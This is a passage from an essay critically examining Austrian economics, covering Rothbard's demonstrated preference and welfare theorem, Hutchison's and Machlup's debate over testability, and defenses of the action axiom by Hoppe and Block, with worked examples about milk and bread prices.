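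Nozick's objection is harder to answer because it starts from a law that Rothbard accepts. According to the law of diminishing marginal utility, each additional unit of a good is worth less to a person than the one before. The law makes sense only if we can say what makes two pounds of butter units of the same good. Austrians hold that a thing is a good because of how people regard it, so the two pounds must be units of the same good because their owner is indifferent between them. Nozick also quoted Mises, who wrote that a person who has to give up one unit considers all of them "equally useful and valuable", and Rothbard, who wrote something similar about pounds of butter. *Two Notes on Preference and Indifference*, by Rothbard's follower Hans-Hermann Hoppe, reproduces both quotations.

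Austrians have been answering Nozick ever since. Walter Block of Loyola University New Orleans gave the first well-known reply in 1980 and summarizes it in *Rejoinder to Machaj on Indifference*. He argues that people can be indifferent between the units of a supply only before they act, not while they act. On his view, a grocer may regard his forty pounds of butter as all alike in the morning, but when he hands one to a customer, he prefers to part with that one.

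It is unclear what this preference could be. The grocer took the nearest pound without looking, and would have handed over the one behind it just as gladly if the customer had asked for it. In *Rejoinder to Block on indifference*, Wysocki objects that Block still cannot make sense of diminishing marginal utility, and that Block's idea of choice comes dangerously close to behaviorism, the study of movements without purposes, which Mises mocked.

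Other Austrians try to solve the problem through how they describe the choice. *A Note on Nozick's Problem* (2011) concedes that nobody can define a stock of a good without indifference, but proposes building the indifference into the description of the options. On this view, the grocer chose between selling a pound of butter and keeping it, not between one pound and another, and he strictly preferred to sell. García, in *A Brief Note on Indifference*, similarly argues that only preferences between ends matter for economics, and that nobody can be indifferent between ends.

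The 2011 note's proposal seems to me the natural way to save the law of marginal utility, but accepting it means conceding most of what Nozick asked for.

Anyone who accepts it has to admit that some choices between particular things, such as one pound or another, express no preference. Wysocki (2021) called the debate inconclusive after more than forty years, and Block has since replied to him again.

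Rothbard also objected that indifference curves assume infinitely small steps, which people cannot see or act on, so he rejected the use of calculus in economics. Caplan replies that this would rule out much of Rothbard's own work. If goods and money come only in visible units, buyers may want one unit more than is for sale at $1.00 and two units fewer at $1.01, so no price makes supply equal demand. Yet Rothbard's books are full of supply and demand lines that cross. Caplan thinks Rothbard should either remove them or admit that smooth curves are a harmless simplification.

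### Free exchange and the State

The most ambitious use of demonstrated preference comes in *Welfare Economics*, the last part of the 1956 essay. Rothbard asked whether economists can say anything about the good of a whole society without making ethical judgments. He accepted that nobody can add one person's satisfaction to another's, so he used the Unanimity Rule, which economists associate with Vilfredo Pareto. Under this rule, a change raises "social utility" if at least one person gains and nobody loses.

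When a family buys a litre of milk for one euro, it demonstrates that it ranks the milk above the euro, and the dairy demonstrates the opposite ranking. Both expect to gain. Nobody else has acted, so nobody else has demonstrated a loss. By the Unanimity Rule, the sale raises social utility. The free market is the name for all such voluntary exchanges, so Rothbard concluded that it always raises social utility.

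Next, the council forbids the sale at one euro. The family and the dairy lose, because they would have made the exchange. The councillors gain, or expect to, since otherwise they would not have passed the ban. Some people gain and others lose, and economists "can therefore say nothing about social utility in this case". Rothbard extended this to everything a government does. All government action depends on taxes, and taxes would not need to be compulsory if everyone were willing to pay the same amount. So somebody always loses, and he concluded that "no act of government whatever can increase social utility".

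These two statements about government contradict each other. If an economist can say nothing about the ban's effect on social utility, she can't say that the ban failed to raise it. Rothbard can avoid the contradiction if "raising social utility" means only passing the Unanimity Rule. The ban then fails because the family loses, but a proposal to lift it also fails because the councillors lose. Caplan concludes that Rothbard's theory supports agnosticism about government action, not opposition to it. The theory also prevents Rothbard from calling piracy, rent control or Soviet communism inefficient, since each benefited somebody.

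Rothbard added in a footnote that many who interfere with the market lose by it themselves in the long run. That may be true, but it is a claim about consequences, not about what the councillors demonstrated by voting. He still thought that an economist who recommends whatever passes the Unanimity Rule would have to advocate "ultra" laissez-faire. In 1957 he defended Mises against a related charge, saying that economics only establishes what follows from a policy, and that Mises favored free markets as a citizen who wanted peace and abundance.

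The argument is also hard to square with Rothbard's own rule against appealing to preferences that no action has demonstrated. He claims that the family loses from the ban, but it never bought the milk at one euro that day, so no action demonstrated its wish to do so. Last week's purchases don't demonstrate it either, because he insists that rankings may change from one moment to the next. It is common sense that the family would have bought the milk, but Rothbard refuses to consider many other common-sense claims about preferences.

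One of these is envy. Rothbard considered a man who hates to see others benefit, and so loses from every sale in town. He replied that the man's opinion of other people's exchanges doesn't count, because he has not acted on it, and his complaints "might be a joke or a literary game or a deliberate lie". He later said the same of a man who publishes a pamphlet against the exchanges. Caplan applies this standard to contracts. When two people sign one, they may have demonstrated only that they wanted to write their names on a piece of paper, perhaps to improve their penmanship. It is hard to see why a signature should be better evidence than a pamphlet of what people prefer.

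Ignoring envy is an ethical judgment, even if envy may seem a poor reason to condemn a sale, and Rothbard claimed to have made no ethical judgments. Caplan adds that if nobody can prove that the envious man loses, nobody can prove that he doesn't, so an economist who waits for proof can't say whether the sale raised social utility. At most, the sale shows that the two people who made it expected to gain.

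Rothbard's prohibition also leads him to reject the standard case for public goods, which are things such as flood defenses that protect people whether or not they have paid. The economist William Baumol had argued that citizens may willingly agree to be taxed for such things, because each would otherwise leave the cost to the rest. Rothbard answered that if they were willing, they would pay without compulsion, and that a single citizen who prefers freedom is enough to break the unanimity. He also saw no harm in people benefiting without paying, and wrote that nobody expects him to pay a tax for enjoying the sight of his neighbor's garden.

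Rothbard's point about the single dissenter is sound, given his rule, but he is wrong to claim that willing people would simply pay. Suppose 100 households could build a flood bank for 10,000 euros, or 100 each, and each household values the bank at 150 euros. All of them would be better off with the bank. But each household saves 100 euros if it stays out and the others build the bank anyway, so many may refuse to pay, and the bank may never be built. Their refusal does not demonstrate that they value the bank at less than 100 euros. Caplan thinks that the costs of bargaining explain most such failures. He suggests that Rothbard would have done better to argue that governments suffer from the same problem, and that markets often solve it in surprising ways.

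Economists close to Rothbard still disagree about how much of the welfare argument survives. Megger (2024) keeps the concept of demonstrated preference but thinks it is not enough to support the conclusions that Rothbard and his followers draw about welfare, monopoly and public goods. In *A defense of Austrian welfare economics*, Fegley and Israel reply to Wysocki and Dominiak, who had argued that an exchange can be just without raising welfare, and vice versa. Fegley and Israel think these critics misunderstand how Austrians use the word "welfare", and that Rothbard's reconstruction remains intact. This defense protects the theory by narrowing the meaning of the word, but the more "welfare" means only what people demonstrate in exchange, the less the theorem helps a voter judge whether a policy will leave people better off in the ordinary sense.

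### The centenary defense

Rothbard would have turned 100 on March 2, 2026. In *Rothbard at 100*, Hoppe (2026) announced a volume of tributes that he and Stephan Kinsella published online that day. A Mises Institute podcast episode, also titled *Rothbard at 100*, lists the reconstruction of welfare economics among Rothbard's five "greatest hits".

In the volume's chapter on method, *Thank You, Murray Rothbard, For Your Extreme "Defense of Extreme Apriorism"* (Polleit 2026), the German economist Thorsten Polleit calls Rothbard's defense "unrefuted to this day", though he admits that it has not made its way into academic debate. He also tries to resolve the apparent disagreement between Rothbard, who called the axiom a law of reality, and Mises, who called it a law of thought. For Aristotle, he explains, a statement and its denial cannot both be true because things themselves cannot have and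 lack the same property in the same respect, so this law of thought is first a law of reality. Rothbard and Mises could therefore both mean that the axiom is true of the world independently of experience.

Followers of Kant, followers of Aristotle and a newer group in Hamburg all consider the axiom certain, and Polleit treats their agreement as a strength. It would be one if all their reasons could be correct at once. But the Hamburg group considers the axiom certain because of what "action" means. If that is right, we still have to answer Hutchison's question of how much we can learn about the world from the axiom.

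Like Mises, Polleit grants that a priori reasoning does not make anyone infallible, and he cites the philosopher Barry Smith, who defended an extreme apriorism that allows for error. This position is reasonable, but a defender who may be mistaken has to deal with objections before using the word "unrefuted". Polleit answers Hutchison's and Machlup's complaints about testing but does not discuss Nozick or Caplan, who found difficulties by reasoning from Rothbard's own premises, as Rothbard had asked his critics to do.

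## Hutchison and the logical empiricists: testable or empty

Nozick and Caplan looked for faults in what Rothbard built on the action axiom. Almost twenty years before Rothbard's article, Terence Hutchison had raised a more basic objection. He thought that we learn nothing about an actual market from pure theory alone, even if the deductions contain no mistakes. His criticism also applied to most other economists of the 1930s, Austrian or not, who reasoned about supply and demand in much the same deductive way as Mises.

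### What a statement rules out

Hutchison (1938), in *Significance and basic postulates of economic theory*, required that the truth or falsity of any finished statement in an empirical science make some conceivable difference that people could notice. The test did not have to be possible yet. Nobody in 1938 had seen the far side of the moon, but the claim that it has mountains would have met his condition, because people knew what a traveller there would see if it were true. A statement that nobody can test directly also qualifies if testable statements follow from it by logic.

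The condition exists because a tautology excludes no possible outcome. Telling a dairy owner that her sales will either fall or not fall after a price rise doesn't help her plan. Hutchison called a complete lack of empirical content the "price" of unconditional certainty.

Hutchison sorted economists' statements by how their assumptions and conclusions are connected. If p stands for some assumptions and q for a conclusion, pure theory consists of statements of the form "if p then q", where q follows from p by logic. An example is "if every household wants less milk at a higher price, then all of them together want less". This is true of every town, including towns where nobody drinks milk, so we can't learn from it what any town is like. In applied theory the economist says "since p, q", asserting p as a fact. The third kind also has the form "if p then q", but q does not follow by logic,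 as in "if milk goes up by ten cents, sales in this town drop within a month". We can describe an exception to such a statement, even though finding one might astonish us.

Hutchison wanted economists to reserve the word "law" for well-supported statements of this third kind. One of his examples was Gresham's law, that bad money drives good money out of circulation. Mises also accepted Gresham's law, but treated it as a theorem about what happens when a government fixes the price of one money in terms of another.

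Hutchison thought pure theory was useful because it gives economists a clear language, draws their attention to what their definitions imply, and lets them infer one factual statement from another. He could therefore have agreed with everything Mises wrote about Pythagoras's theorem, as long as someone still made the measurements to which it is applied.

In this part of the book, Hutchison mistakenly takes the deductive form of economic theory as proof that it has no content, as Bruce Caldwell points out in *Beyond Positivism* (1982). Caldwell's example is a valid deduction whose conclusion, that all flounders have wings, is a false statement about real fish. In the same way, "milk sales will fall" does not become true by definition just because an economist has deduced it.

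Caldwell is right, and his point refutes the quick argument that economics must be empty because it is deductive. But Hutchison's own classification allows for the flounders. Anyone who asserts the conclusion is saying "since p, q", and has to defend p. Caldwell's correction therefore shifts the dispute from the form of economic theory to its particular statements, where Hutchison had a better argument.

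### The price of bread

Hutchison applied his condition to the law of demand, that if the price of a good rises, ceteris paribus, people buy less of it. In a discussion available online as *The "Ceteris Paribus" Assumption* (2014), he asks whether someone who denies this law has the facts wrong or only misunderstands how economists use "rise in price" and "amount demanded". He thought economists usually left this unclear, and perhaps sometimes meant the law as a claim about facts and sometimes as a definition.

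Without the clause, the law is a claim about facts, and it has exceptions. Hutchison mentions the well-known case of poor people who buy more bread when bread becomes dearer. A made-up family shows how this can happen. It needs ten dinners a week and has 18 euros to spend on them. A bread dinner costs 1 euro and a meat dinner 3 euros. The family prefers meat, so it buys as much as it can afford:

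6 × 1 + 4 × 3 = 18.

Now the price of a bread dinner rises to 1.50 euros. Six bread dinners and four meat dinners would cost 21 euros, which the family doesn't have. To get ten dinners it has to give up some of the meat:

8 × 1.50 + 2 × 3 = 18.

Its income, its tastes and the price of meat have not changed, but it buys a third more bread at the higher price.

A defender of the law can answer that other things were not equal, because the higher price of bread made the family poorer. This is a good answer if he says beforehand that purchasing power is one of the things that must stay equal. He could then predict that the family would buy no more bread than before if it also received 3 euros to make up for the price rise. Researchers could test this by giving 3 euros to some real families, provided that the families' tastes stay the same during the test. But the revised law only covers price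 rises that come with compensation. Price rises don't normally come with it, so a mayor can't use the revised law to predict whether a tax on bread will reduce bread-eating.

Hutchison's main worry was the defender who makes no list. Let R mean that the price rises, E that other things are equal and F that people buy less. The law is

(R and E) → F.

If the price rises and people don't buy less, it follows that E is false. Scientists in every field reason this way, and it does no harm if they can check separately whether E was false. An economist might find, for example, that the summer was hot. But if her only evidence against E is that people didn't buy less, she is arguing in a circle, and no report from any town could conflict with her law. Hutchison pointed out that someone could then defend the opposite law just as well, by claiming that, ceteris paribus, people buy *more* when the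 price rises, and that in every town where they bought less, other things were not equal.

Hutchison thought the wording of a law does not show how its defenders use it. He compared such a law to the statement that all gases expand when heated. Suppose chemists found a substance that behaved like a gas except that it did not expand when heated. They would suspect the experiment at first, but if the result held up, they would have to either give up the law or refuse to call the substance a gas. Chemists who would always refuse have turned the law into a definition, though they may not know it until such a substance turns up.

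He also used an example from John Maynard Keynes to show that the confusion matters for policy. Keynes contrasted the claim that, when people become less ready to spend, investment will rise, ceteris paribus, with the claim that employment will fall, ceteris paribus. Suppose total spending is 100, of which 80 is consumption and 20 investment, and consumption drops to 70. If the "other things" held equal include total spending, investment must rise to 30. If they include investment, total spending must fall to 90 and people lose their jobs. Both results are arithmetic. A finance minister needs to know whether total spending or investment will in fact stay constant, which "ceteris paribus" doesn't specify.

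Hutchison would allow the ceteris paribus clause only for a generalization that has been verified in a large percentage of cases and whose exceptions are of a "clearly describable type". He added that physicists can do without the clause because the other factors in their experiments follow known laws. For example, an engineer who can calculate air resistance doesn't have to hold it constant.

Caldwell accepts much of this but thinks Hutchison drew too strong a conclusion. An economist who always blames the other things when her law fails makes it unfalsifiable, but not true by definition. Even to show that economic laws are unfalsifiable, Hutchison would have had to show that economists regularly save them this way. This is a fair demand, and Hutchison gave examples but no systematic evidence, so his argument is strongest when applied to one law and one defender at a time. For the town with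 no unsold milk, Hutchison would have asked what Mises would conclude if he looked for dairies giving away loaves and found none.

### What the dairies know

Hutchison thought that economists had also built an unstated factual assumption into their idea of rational behavior. In most theory, economists assume that households seek the greatest satisfaction and firms the greatest profit, and deduce from this what people will do. But we can't deduce how many litres a dairy owner will bring to market just from knowing that she wants the greatest profit. We also have to assume that she knows how to get it, which requires knowing future prices, her customers' tastes and what the other dairies will do. Hutchison called this assumption "perfect expectation". He observed that when we call an investor stupid, we usually mean that he was wrong to expect his plan to work, not that he was trying to earn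 less than he could.

Expectations can come true without being perfect. An owner may bring 80 litres, expect to make 30 euros and make 30. She is satisfied, although she would have made 40 with 100 litres. Another owner brings 100 litres and makes 40 euros, the most anyone could have made that day. But he had hoped for 60, so he is disappointed, changes his plan and does worse next time. According to Hutchison, economists used "perfect", "correct" and "undisappointed" interchangeably, and so could believe that people who want to reach the best position will reach it and stay there.

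Friedrich Hayek made a closely related point in *Economics and Knowledge*, a lecture published in 1937. He thought that the pure logic of choice consists of tautologies, and that economists can explain what happens in a market only if they add statements about how people acquire knowledge. Hutchison presented a paper at Hayek's seminar in London in March 1938.

This criticism affects the standard theory of equilibrium more than it affects Mises, who held that action always involves uncertainty. But it still affects what an economist can predict from one of his theorems. In the milk example, the price floor leads dairies to bring 120 litres when households want only 70. If the dairies expect households to buy only 70, they will bring 70 and make cheese from the rest, so no milk will go unsold. Mises's claim about the minimum price may still be true, because some sellers would have sold more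 at the legal price. However, an inspector who counts leftover cartons will find none, and under Rothbard's rule against questionnaires, she could not ask the dairies how much they would have liked to sell.

Hutchison did not think more realistic assumptions would solve the problem by themselves. Economists would need extensive statistics to find out which assumptions are realistic, and might then discover that little follows from them. He recommended studying directly how much people plan, act from habit, or learn from their mistakes. He allowed that a rough armchair guess might turn out to be fairly accurate, but only a test would show whether it was.

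### Robbins, Vienna and the word "positivist"

Hutchison's disagreement with Lionel Robbins began before the book. According to O'Brien's memoir *Terence Wilmot Hutchison*, Robbins's approach was the main target of Hutchison's first paper, on tautologies in economic theory. Hutchison showed Robbins a draft, they discussed it amicably, and after the war Robbins helped him get a post at the London School of Economics. Robbins claimed less than Mises did. Caldwell notes that the term "a priori" never appears in Robbins's *Essay*, and that Robbins left room for dispute about the exact logical status of his basic principles.

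In an appendix to his 1938 book, Hutchison disputed Mises's 1933 claim that science had shown every alternative to capitalism to be self-contradictory. He argued that deduction alone could not settle the choice between planning and free markets. He was equally critical of the planners, who made confident generalizations without offering concrete proposals for running an economy.

The empiricist philosophers in Vienna had no common view of Mises. Otto Neurath, an economist and one of the leaders of the Vienna Circle, openly opposed him. Neurath wanted planners to calculate in physical quantities, such as tonnes of coal and hours of work, without money prices. Mises criticized his proposals in a 1920 essay arguing that socialist planners cannot calculate, and Neurath attacked the essay in return. They disagreed as sharply about method. Neurath thought that sympathetic understanding of other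 people may help a scholar, as a good cup of coffee does, but that neither belongs among her results. Mises thought that an economist who ignored people's purposes could not even recognize a sale.

Felix Kaufmann, a philosopher of law, attended both the Circle's meetings and Mises's private seminar. According to Kizilkaya (2003), he influenced a 1937 article in which Hutchison, a year before his book, separated tautologies from scientific statements. Karl Menger, a mathematician and the son of the Austrian school's founder, also belonged to the Circle. He found that economists' supposed proofs of one of their laws were faulty. Mises's brother Richard, another mathematician, wrote a textbook of positivism.

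Politics alone is unlikely to explain the quarrel about method. Neurath and Mises also fought over socialism, but Kaufmann had no such quarrel with Mises, and he still helped Hutchison arrive at a distinction that Hutchison used against economists who claimed certain knowledge of markets.

Historians still disagree about whether Hutchison was a positivist. Caldwell thinks he came close to saying so, since he cited the Circle's members and called for a line between scientific and speculative statements and for more empirical studies. *Machlup's misrepresentation of Hutchison's methodology* presents him as a more moderate empiricist, who drew on logical positivism but mainly wanted to replace the abstract deductive method with a more inductive one. Other defenders regard even the 1938 book's positivism as inessential.

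O'Brien's memoir supports the moderate reading in some respects. Hutchison named David Hume as an influence, and he was willing to compare one person's satisfaction with another's, though no data could check such comparisons. He later admitted that he went too far in modelling economics on the natural sciences. The label matters less than the space historians have given it suggests, because someone can ask what would count against the law of demand without holding any theory about which sentences have meaning.

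### Knight on purposes

Frank Knight did more than anyone else to establish the label, in *"What is Truth" in Economics?* (1940), the long article that Hutchison answered from Baghdad. Knight thought Hutchison had misunderstood both physics and economics. Like Mises, he held that an observer has to know about purposes to recognize a purchase at all. He thought we know about purposes because we have them ourselves and talk to one another, and that nobody can observe them the way a physicist observes a falling weight.

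He added that physicists depend on the same kind of knowledge. A physicist who checks a colleague's reading has to assume that the colleague understands the instrument, reports honestly and means the same thing by "three centimetres". On this view, people must already know something about each other's minds before they can test anything together. Hutchison agreed that testing is a social activity.

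Hutchison and Knight disagreed about what anyone can conclude from introspection. Hutchison thought that an economist can get a good idea from examining her own motives but cannot establish a general law, because she has examined only one person. If she asks others, she has begun to collect evidence, and psychologists warn that people's explanations of their own behavior are often self-justifying. In his 1941 reply, Hutchison quoted a footnote in which Knight had once called himself "a radical empiricist in logic", and adopted the phrase as a statement of his own position.

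His more serious answer came from his years in Bonn, where he had written the book among supporters of Hitler. He thought a scientist's only weapon against cranks and propagandists was "firm, persistent appeal to testing by the facts". A believer in a persecuting creed also finds his principles self-evident, and may be as sincere as an economist.

An economist who followed Neurath strictly would have very little to study. But Knight's argument has the same limit as Mises's. It doesn't answer Hutchison's question about the price of bread, because a shopper who knows from within that she has purposes may still not know whether she would buy less bread at 1.50 euros. Nor does Knight's article defend Mises, since Knight denied that we know the basic principles a priori.

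Other reviewers raised difficulties about testing itself. Alfred Stonier claimed that all economic data are products of economic theory. Edmund Whittaker objected that testing is much more complicated in practice than Hutchison seemed to realize, because the available data are far removed from economists' concepts. Whittaker had a good point, since sales figures show how many cartons a shop sold but not how many more it could have sold at the same price. This makes a test harder to interpret, but a law that is hard to test is still different from one that its defenders protect against every result.

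### Machlup's machine

The most important reply came from Fritz Machlup. In *The Problem of Verification in Economics* (1955), he called Hutchison an "ultra-empiricist" who wanted to test every assumption separately. Machlup thought that scientists don't work like this, and he pictured an economic theory as a machine. Some of its parts are fixed, above all the assumption that firms try to maximize profit and households try to maximize satisfaction. The economist changes other parts to fit the case, such as how many sellers compete or whether the product spoils. She then feeds in a change, and the machine produces a result.

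Suppose the change is a new ten-cent tax on each litre of milk, and the result is a higher price and lower sales. According to Machlup, the economist has to observe the tax and the sales, and should choose exchangeable parts that suit the town. She does not have to test the fixed part by itself, and may keep it as long as the machine gives good results and nobody has built a better one. In his 1957 article, reprinted by Mises Daily, Rothbard recognized this as essentially the position of the Chicago economist Milton Friedman, who had argued two years before Machlup that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and not by the realism of its assumptions.

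Hutchison answered in 1956 that he had never demanded a separate test of every assumption. His 1938 text supports this, since it accepts any statement from which testable ones can be deduced. Machlup was not convinced, and called his own rejoinder an answer to a "reluctant" ultra-empiricist. Caldwell finds Hutchison's response ambiguous, with some reason, because Hutchison also wanted economists to investigate how people really form their plans, which goes well beyond checking a theory's results. *Machlup's misrepresentation of Hutchison's methodology* nevertheless concludes that Machlup had no good evidence for calling Hutchison an ultra-empiricist, and this seems right on the narrow question of separate tests.

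Machlup's machine needs a definite fixed part to produce a definite result. If the dairy owner tries to make as much money as possible, the economist can work out roughly what she will do about the tax. If she maximizes psychic profit instead, as Rothbard's entrepreneur did when he employed his nephew, she may raise the price, or she may pay the tax herself because she is fond of her customers. The economist then can't predict whether the price will rise. So Machlup can exempt the fixed part from separate testing only if it helps produce a prediction that could be wrong, which is what Hutchison had asked for.

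A failed prediction also doesn't by itself show which assumption is wrong. If sales go up after the tax, the mistake may be in the assumption about profit, the assumption about competition, or something nobody thought of. Melitz (1965), in *Friedman and Machlup on the Significance of Testing Economic Assumptions*, distinguishes "generative" assumptions, from which the economist derives her hypothesis, from "auxiliary" ones about the circumstances of the test. If the auxiliary assumptions are false, any result of the test is weaker evidence about the hypothesis. For instance, if a large dairy in the next town burned down in the week of the tax, the sales figures are weak evidence about whether owners aim at profit. Economists therefore have to examine assumptions even if they want to judge a theory only by its results.

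Some Austrians would like to read Mises in Machlup's way. Zanotti and Cachanosky (2015), in *Implications of Machlup's Interpretation of Mises's Epistemology*, consider Machlup's reading at least as plausible as Rothbard's, and argue that on this reading most criticism of Austrian economics as aprioristic is misdirected. If the action axiom is only the fixed part of a machine, critics can no longer complain that Austrians claim special insight, but the axiom's defenders must let the machine's performance count for or against the axiom. This position is reasonable but hard to find in *Human Action*, where Mises tells readers to accept every conclusion in which they can find no logical error.

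### The criterion and its own test

In *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*, Mises asked whether the Vienna Circle's principle about meaningful statements is itself true by definition or testable by experience. He argued that observation could not establish that these are the only kinds of knowledge. If the principle is true by definition, it only records how the Circle used the word "meaningful", and he was free to use it differently. He concluded that the empiricists were relying on a synthetic a priori claim of their own, and a false one. Hans-Hermann Hoppe later made this argument a main part of his defense of praxeology.

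The objection succeeds against anyone who presents the principle as a discovery about the limits of knowledge. Karl Popper avoided it by proposing his distinction between science and other inquiry as a convention, which people can judge by how well science goes when they follow it. But a proposal doesn't bind people who reject it, as Mises did.

Hutchison needs a much weaker claim. If a statement is compatible with every conceivable observation, learning that it is true gives people no reason to expect one observation more than another. This claim is true because of what "compatible" means. Empiricists have always accepted analytic statements, so it passes their test, and Mises could hardly reject it either. It does not imply that such a statement is meaningless or that nobody could know it by reflection, but a dairy owner who accepts such a statement has to look elsewhere for help in planning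 her sales.

A statement can have empirical content without being falsifiable. "Somewhere there is a household that buys more milk whenever the price rises" cannot be falsified, even in principle, because the household might always be one that nobody has visited yet. But the statement is not empty, since someone might find the household tomorrow. Hutchison sometimes wrote as if only falsifiable statements have content. His broader condition, that it must make a noticeable difference whether a statement is true or false, correctly counts this one as having content, and it is the better version of his view.

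### Do the critics beg the question?

By the time Caldwell wrote, most economists dismissed praxeology without much argument. Mark Blaug, a historian of economics and a follower of Popper, called Mises's writings on method "cranky" and quoted Paul Samuelson, who said such claims made him tremble for the reputation of his subject. Caldwell did not accept praxeology either, but he thought these reactions were themselves dogmatic. He noted that Mises had anticipated many of the usual complaints. For example, finding a foolish or habitual action does not refute Mises, because he calls all purposeful behavior rational.

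Caldwell also thought that the remaining attacks assume what is in dispute. Mises gave reasons for thinking that economists know their axioms without testing them and that market data cannot test the theorems. A critic who replies that praxeology is unscientific because its claims are untestable only restates the disagreement. Caldwell doubted that Popper's rules suit a social science like economics, so critics may have been holding Mises to a standard that their own theories would fail. He advised them to work through the first seven chapters of *Human Action* and respond to the arguments there.

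This is good advice, and it counts against some of Hutchison's language, since calling a theory "pseudo-science" does not help a reader judge Mises's reasons. But Hutchison can also put his question in terms that Mises accepted. Mises wrote about price controls because he thought governments should know what their measures will do. Suppose an Austrian economist warns a councillor, before she votes on a minimum price for milk, that some of the milk will go unsold. If he means that she should expect leftover milk or disappointed dairies, he has told her something useful, and she can check whether it happens. If he would stand by his theorem whatever she found, she still has to ask him or somebody else how much unsold milk to expect.

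## Is the action axiom a fact, a definition or a convention?

Austrian economists start from the axiom that human beings act. Hutchison doubted that anyone could learn much about the world from such a statement, and its defenders disagree about how they know it. Some call it a fact that nobody can deny without contradiction. Barry Smith thinks people can know such truths without observation and still get them wrong. Linsbichler recommends treating the axiom as a rule of language, which economists adopt because it is useful. Mises wanted it to be both informative about the world and absolutely certain, which is difficult because rules of language are not informative about the world and ordinary facts about people are never quite certain.

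### The argument from denial

The best-known defense of the action axiom is that anyone who tries to deny it implicitly admits it. Hoppe (1995), in *Economic Science and the Austrian Method*, a book based on lectures from 1987, follows Kant in calling such axioms self-evident. An axiom can be self-evident in this sense without feeling obvious, and it may be harder to discover than the fact that leaves are green. Hoppe's argument has five steps.

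1. A critic stands up at a conference and says, "Human beings do not act."
2. She says this on purpose. She wants to persuade the audience, uses speech as her means, gives up whatever else she could have done with those minutes, and may fail.
3. Her statement is therefore an action, as Mises defines the word.
4. She is a human being, so at least one human being acts.
5. What she said is therefore false, and it would be false whoever said it.

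Philosophers call this a performative contradiction, because the act of making the claim refutes it. Hoppe also argues that observation cannot cast doubt on the axiom. Someone who watches the critic sees only moving lips and hands, so Hoppe thinks nobody could have learned the axiom by watching people. He adds that observing is itself an action, so nobody could observe a world in which action had ceased.

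A woman who says aloud, "Nobody in this room is speaking", refutes herself in the same way. We learn from her remark that somebody in the room is speaking at that moment, but not whether anyone is speaking next door or whether the room will be silent in an hour.

Hoppe's argument has the same limit. Let H(x) mean that x is a human being and A(x, t) that x acts at time t. If the critic c speaks at time t₀, we can conclude

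H(c) and A(c, t₀).

To apply a theorem about action to the milk market, an economist needs a much broader premise:

for every household h that decides about milk on Tuesday, A(h, Tuesday).

That the critic acts does not logically imply that the households do. Even the general claim that all human beings act can be denied without the self-contradiction Hoppe describes, as when a nurse says that a patient in a coma is not acting. Linsbichler words the axiom more carefully, saying that people behave purposefully "at least sometimes", which is true of the patient if she acted before her accident. But an economist who accepts this weaker axiom still has to find out whether the households were acting on Tuesday.

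Walter Block (2025) defends the argument from denial in *The synthetic a priori. Rejoinder to Linsbichler*. He imagines a world in which the apes died out before humans could evolve, and the wind one day blows some leaves into the shape of the words "man acts". Block says that the sentence is false in this case, but would be necessarily true if a man had written it.

But a necessary truth could not have been false, and Block has just described a world in which the action axiom is false. He has found a sentence that is true whenever a human being asserts it, as "I am able to write" is true whenever somebody writes it. Such a sentence can still state a fact that might have been otherwise. Linsbichler avoids the difficulty by reading the axiom as a statement about whatever is human. On that reading it is true in the world of the leaves, but only because that world has no humans and therefore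 no exceptions.

Some critics would not grant the third step. A behaviorist, who explains behavior without purposes, could describe her own remark at the conference as sounds that her training and the chairman's question produced. Hoppe can answer that anyone who offers reasons to an audience must regard herself as aiming at something. This is a good reply in debate, because it is odd to ask people to weigh your reasons while denying that you have any. But it shows only what she must assume in order to argue, and people sometimes have to assume things that are false. The same objection applies to Hoppe's similar argument that anyone who acts must presuppose causes that operate constantly. A farmer mending a fence must count on the posts to hold, but they may give way.

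### Other people's purposes

An old complaint against Kant is that if necessary truths only describe how our minds must work, it is unclear why the rest of the world should fit them. Hoppe thought Mises had solved this problem by recognizing that a mind belongs to somebody who acts with a body. When the farmer drives in a post, she carries out her plan in the physical world. Hoppe concludes that ends and means are features of reality as much as they are thoughts. This is plausible for the farmer's own actions, but economists mostly study her customers, whose purposes she does not know the way she knows her own.

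Linsbichler's main objection to Rothbard concerns this step. Suppose Rothbard is certain, from reflection, that he has goals. He also claims that everyone can confirm the axiom, as several surveyors can confirm the length of a wall. But to confirm "Mary acts" in that way, several people would have to look into Mary's mind, and only Mary can do this. Even if everybody on earth reported the same inner discovery, each of us would still have to infer from our own case that other people's reports describe the same thing. That inference is inductive, and Rothbard thought induction neither possible nor necessary in the study of action.

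Mises made a similar admission in 1957, when he wrote that nobody can satisfactorily demonstrate by reasoning that another person aims at ends. Scheall, in *The Vacuity of Ludwig von Mises's Apriorism*, finds this odd given Mises's claims of absolute certainty. He also thinks that economists who trust introspection have confused convenience with reliability. Examining your own mind is easier than running an experiment, but that does not make it more reliable.

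Block replies that the idea of a human being who does not act makes no more sense than that of a square circle. He thinks the only human being who does not act is a dead one, and he challenges Linsbichler to name a living example. The patient in a coma seems to be one. Mises himself gave another in the first chapter of *Human Action*, where he wrote that a newborn child is not yet an acting being. He added that people permanently unable to act lack the essential feature of humanity, although biologists and lawmakers count them as human.

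Anyone who says this has started to use "human" to mean "able to act", which makes the axiom true by definition. Linsbichler notes that Rothbard can't use this defense. Rothbard wanted the axiom to describe the world, so he needs a meaning of "human" that people can apply before they know who acts.

A defender could make the weaker claim that nearly all adults act for much of the day. This is true and enough for most of economics, and Hutchison never doubted it. But it is a fact with exceptions, and people learn it by living with one another. An economist who relies on it can't be more certain of her conclusions than she is of this fact.

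Block also gives the example of Joe, who buys a hat from Sally for 20 dollars, perhaps only because he hopes for a date with her. Block argues that if the purchase were mere behavior, like a sneeze, nobody could deduce that both sides expect to gain from trade. That is correct, but the theorem about trade depends on the premise that the purchase was an action, so Block can't use the theorem as evidence for that premise.

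Elsewhere in the same reply he concedes the main point, agreeing with Linsbichler that the axiom alone can't tell us whether a piece of human behavior is an action. He says that a reasonably intelligent person has to judge, and compares this with logic, where the law of non-contradiction does not decide by itself whether a given speech is coherent. The comparison is fair, but every application of praxeology to an actual sale still depends on a judgment that may be wrong.

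### Ants, thermostats and habits

The critical appraisal *Praxeology* (2025), in the journal *Philosophy of the Social Sciences*, poses a dilemma for Mises's followers. If the action axiom has psychological content, evidence about people's minds could refute it, but if it has none, it also fits ants and machines.

Mises says that a person acts only when he feels uneasy, has an idea of something better and expects his own behavior to help. Read literally, these conditions describe what goes on in the person's mind, so whether they hold is a question of fact. Suppose a man buys a carton of milk on his way home. On this reading, he felt some lack, pictured an evening with milk and expected the purchase to bring it about. This may be false if he picked up the carton from habit and then found two others in the fridge.

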